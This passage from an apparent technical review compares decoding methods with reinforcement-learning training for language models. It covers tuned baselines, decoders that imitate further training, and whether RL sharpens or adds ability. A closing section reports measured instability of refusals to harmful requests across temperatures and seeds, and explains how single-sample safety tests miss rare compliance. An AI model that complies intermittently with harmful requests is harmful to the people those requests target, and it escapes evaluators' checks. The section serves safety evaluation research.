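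For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Li and colleagues also tried top-k, top-p, both together and a neighbouring temperature, on 128 MATH-500 questions. The untrained model's single-sample accuracy was 55.3% at the best of these settings, compared with 75.4% for the trained model. Part of the difference arises because the untrained model reached the length limit more often, in 159 to 187 of 1,024 responses depending on the setting, compared with 16 for the trained model. But even if every wrong response that reached the limit were counted as correct, the untrained model would not exceed 71.6% at any of these settings.

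Another test is whether any decoder of this type could make the untrained model match the trained one exactly. Temperature, top-k and top-p never change which token ranks first. Li and colleagues gave both models the same 240 unfinished responses and compared their predictions for the next token. In seven cases the top-ranked token clearly differed, so no such decoder could produce an exact match. The single temperature that brought the untrained model closest to the trained one was about 0.91, far from the 0.3 that had given the untrained model its best scores. Training therefore did more than lower the model's temperature. However, the test does not show that those seven changes caused the gain in accuracy.

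Text from the trained model also helped the untrained one. On 107 questions, the untrained model at temperature 0.3 answered correctly 55.4% of the time when it continued its own opening of up to 128 tokens, and 68.5% when it continued an equally long opening from the trained model. With no opening, it scored 57.8%. Most of the advantage came from 19 questions on which the untrained model's opening had stopped early, nearly always because the model was about to state a final answer. On the other 88 questions, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Training may have taught the model mainly to work through a problem before answering.

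Li and colleagues chose both the baseline temperature and the trained model's checkpoint on the evaluation benchmarks, which inflates both scores. In the main comparison, they tested the trained model only at temperature 1, so that comparison has no result for the trained model with a tuned decoder. They matched the number of responses and the length limit, but not total computation. They also acknowledge that a decoder that searches over whole responses might do better than the ones they tried.

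The baseline also looks weak next to other work. On MATH-500, Li and colleagues' untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.2% at temperature 0.3. Ji and colleagues got 72.6% from the same model on the same problems at temperature 0.25, close to the 77.2% that Li and colleagues report after training. Different prompts and answer checking probably explain much of this gap, since the checking program could not extract an answer from about a fifth of the untrained model's responses in the 128-question test. A better prompt might therefore have provided some of the gain without training, so the prompt needs to be chosen as carefully as the temperature.

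### Decoders that imitate further training

Some decoders use a trained model to estimate what different training would have produced. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, vary the strength of the KL penalty this way without retraining. Since the optimal policy is the reference model's distribution times exp(r/β), rescaled, dividing the trained model's probabilities by the reference model's recovers exp(r/β), up to a constant. Raising that ratio to the power λ gives the policy for a penalty of β/λ:

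π_{β/λ}(y) = π_ref(y)^(1−λ) · π_β(y)^λ / Z

This is a geometric mixture of the two models. Setting λ = 0 gives the reference model, λ = 1 gives the trained model, and λ = 2 gives the model that training with half the penalty should have produced. In the toy model from the first section, "B y" has probability 0.36 under the reference model and 0.60 after training at β = 1. With λ = 4, the mixture gives it probability 0.968, the same probability that training at β = 0.25 would give.

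Computing Z requires a sum over all responses, so the practical decoder mixes logits one token at a time:

softmax(λ h_β + (1 − λ) h_ref)

where h_β and h_ref are the two models' logits. This is only an approximation because, like per-token temperature, it rescales at every step. The error is small in the toy model, where the token-level version gives "B y" 0.964, because the two models agree about everything that follows A. The formula also assumes that training reached the exact optimum, which real training does not.

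Liu and colleagues checked the approximation by retraining. They trained a summarisation model at β = 0.1, then compared mixtures for penalties between 0.2 and 0.01 with models trained at those strengths. An AI judge rated the two sets similarly, and in both sets a penalty weaker than 0.1 gave better summaries. In other tasks, text generated at high λ became incoherent or copied the input word for word. Mixing also doubles the time and memory needed for decoding, so Liu and colleagues suggest using it to find a good penalty and then retraining once.

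*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer et al., 2026) takes the same idea much further. It observes that even an optimally trained policy keeps some of the reference model's preferences. If the reference model makes a worse response 100 times as likely as a better one, training at β = 0.1 reverses their order only if the rewards differ by more than 0.1 × log 100, or 0.46. The paper's decoder therefore picks the token whose probability rose by the largest factor during training, considering only tokens at least a tenth as likely as the top token under the trained model.

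Suppose three tokens had probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.01 before training and have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.04 after it. The ratios of the new probabilities to the old ones are 0.83, 1.5 and 4. The decoder excludes the third token because its new probability is below the threshold of 0.05, then picks the second because it has the highest remaining ratio. Greedy decoding would pick the first. Among the allowed tokens, the logit mixture makes the same choice as the decoder when λ grows without limit. The threshold guards against the incoherence that Liu and colleagues saw.

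Berdoz and colleagues compared the new decoder with others that use about as much compute, including best-of-2 and a logit mixture, on models trained with DPO. The new decoder earned the highest average reward for all four models on all six preference datasets. Forty people who judged responses from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model preferred it to greedy decoding 58.7% of the time and to best-of-2 73.5% of the time. Results were mixed for models trained with PPO.

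Both decoders need a trained model, so they add columns to the grid without replacing training. They show that the usual decoder can fail to use some of what a model learned in training. Training on a decoder's responses can also put that unused part back into the weights. With a tenth of the human preference data, a model that Berdoz and colleagues trained on their decoder's responses came close to one trained on all the data.

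### Sharpening or new ability

Karan and Du's power sampling nearly matched reinforcement learning on MATH500 without any further training of the model. Outside mathematics, it sometimes did better. On HumanEval, Karan and Du report 57.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with power sampling and 53.7% after GRPO, though the GRPO training used only mathematics problems. Power sampling also beat the GRPO model on MATH500 when given several attempts per problem, and with many attempts it matched the model without GRPO.

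These results support the view that reinforcement learning mainly sharpens a model, raising the probability of solutions it could already produce. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level word problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong with greedy decoding before training but got right afterward. The model before training solved all 29 within 64 samples. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points, but the model scored higher at pass@64 without it.

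The claim has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that the untrained model can find the solutions if it samples often enough. Softmax gives every token some probability, so this is true of any solution given enough samples, and the claim is meaningful only for a stated number of samples. The strong version is that raising the untrained model's response probabilities to a power would give roughly the same model as training.

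*What RL Brings to Reasoning* tested the strong version on harder problems, with the same length limit for every method. The table gives single-sample accuracy.

| Model and test | Greedy | Temperature 0.6 | Power sampling | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, MATH-500 | 71.80 | 71.10 | 73.45 | 84.37 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, AIME 2024 | 16.67 | 10.00 | 9.58 | 23.13 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, AIME 2025 | 13.33 | 9.58 | 13.75 | 22.92 |
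| Qwen3-8B-Base, AIME 2024 | 20.00 | 20.00 | 16.67 | 26.67 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, AIME 2025 | 23.33 | 20.83 | 20.42 | 26.25 |

Power sampling closed less than a fifth of the gap on MATH-500 and gave no consistent gain on AIME. The sampler may explain some of this shortfall. The share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and more of them ended in repetition, so a better way of sampling from p^α might score higher.

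The same paper then let the trained model choose the token wherever the two models' top choices differed, about 4% of positions, and left the rest to the untrained model. Across 120 AIME problems, this raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. When the untrained model's top token replaced the trained model's at the later disagreements, accuracy reached only 14.7%. So the gain depends on a few choices that the untrained model ranks below its top choice, and no temperature would reproduce them. Some of these choices are superficial, however. Making the untrained model begin every response with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain.

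Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, used reinforcement learning to compare the two explanations. In some runs they trained the model to sharpen its own distribution, and in others they also rewarded success on the task. On mathematics problems with three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, sharpening gave limited gains, while the task reward gave larger and more stable ones. This comparison avoids the weaknesses of any particular sampler, because training does the sharpening.

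*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) found that ordinary best-of-N often matched or beat a faster version of power sampling. On GPQA, an untrained Qwen model scored 32.2% with best-of-N and 28.0% with that power sampler. High scores from power sampling are therefore weak evidence that sharpening itself caused the gains, unless the comparison includes other decoders that generate as much text.

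The strongest argument that training adds new ability comes from *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), which argues that training on solvable sub-tasks lets a model build longer solutions that it previously lacked. If a solution takes 30 steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.7, it succeeds about once in 44,000 attempts. Raising that probability to 0.95 lets it succeed about once in five. Training has only made each step more reliable, but the model can now produce a full solution that it would not have found before in any realistic number of samples.

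This would explain why experiments disagree. The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that training sharpens a model where it already succeeds and may produce new behaviour near the limit of what it can do. The length of training may also matter. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, another 2,000 steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even when the scoring ignored answer format. All the models in these experiments had at most 14 billion parameters, and many of the runs were short, so the results are weak evidence of how much large commercial training runs add.

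### Refusals across temperatures and seeds

Safety tests usually fix the decoder as well. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how much refusals depend on the decoder by giving 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. An AI judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received different labels across the 20 runs.

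Temperature explains only part of this. Greedy decoding should give the same response every time, but at temperature 0 labels still varied between seeds for 7.8% of requests on average. Small rounding differences on the graphics processors changed some of the texts, and the judge sometimes gave identical texts different labels. At temperature 1 the figure was 19.4%, so the increase of about 12 points is a better estimate of the effect of random sampling. Much of the variation was between partial compliance and refusal, and counting partial compliance as refusal lowered the overall share of requests with changing labels from 24.9% to 11.4%. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable.

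The average rate of compliance did not follow the same pattern and was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, possibly because less coherent responses failed to answer the request. But *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that safety failures became more frequent as temperature rose and did not disappear at low temperatures. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) also found that refusals became less reliable under direct sampling at higher temperatures. It proposes a decoder that sends some requests to greedy decoding before any high-temperature sampling, so the model returns the same refusal for every seed. A developer can't assume that a score at one temperature holds at another, or predict whether it will rise or fall.

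When testing at a single setting, the number of samples matters most at high temperatures. With Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority label of five responses generated at the same temperature in 98.7% of cases under greedy decoding and 90.3% at temperature 1. These figures somewhat overstate agreement because the single response was one of the five. Larsen recommends one sample per request for greedy decoding, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones.

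A majority label can still hide rare failures. If a model complies with a request in 10% of its responses at the temperature users get, the majority label will almost always be a refusal. A test with one response finds no compliance 90% of the time, and a test with five finds none 59% of the time.
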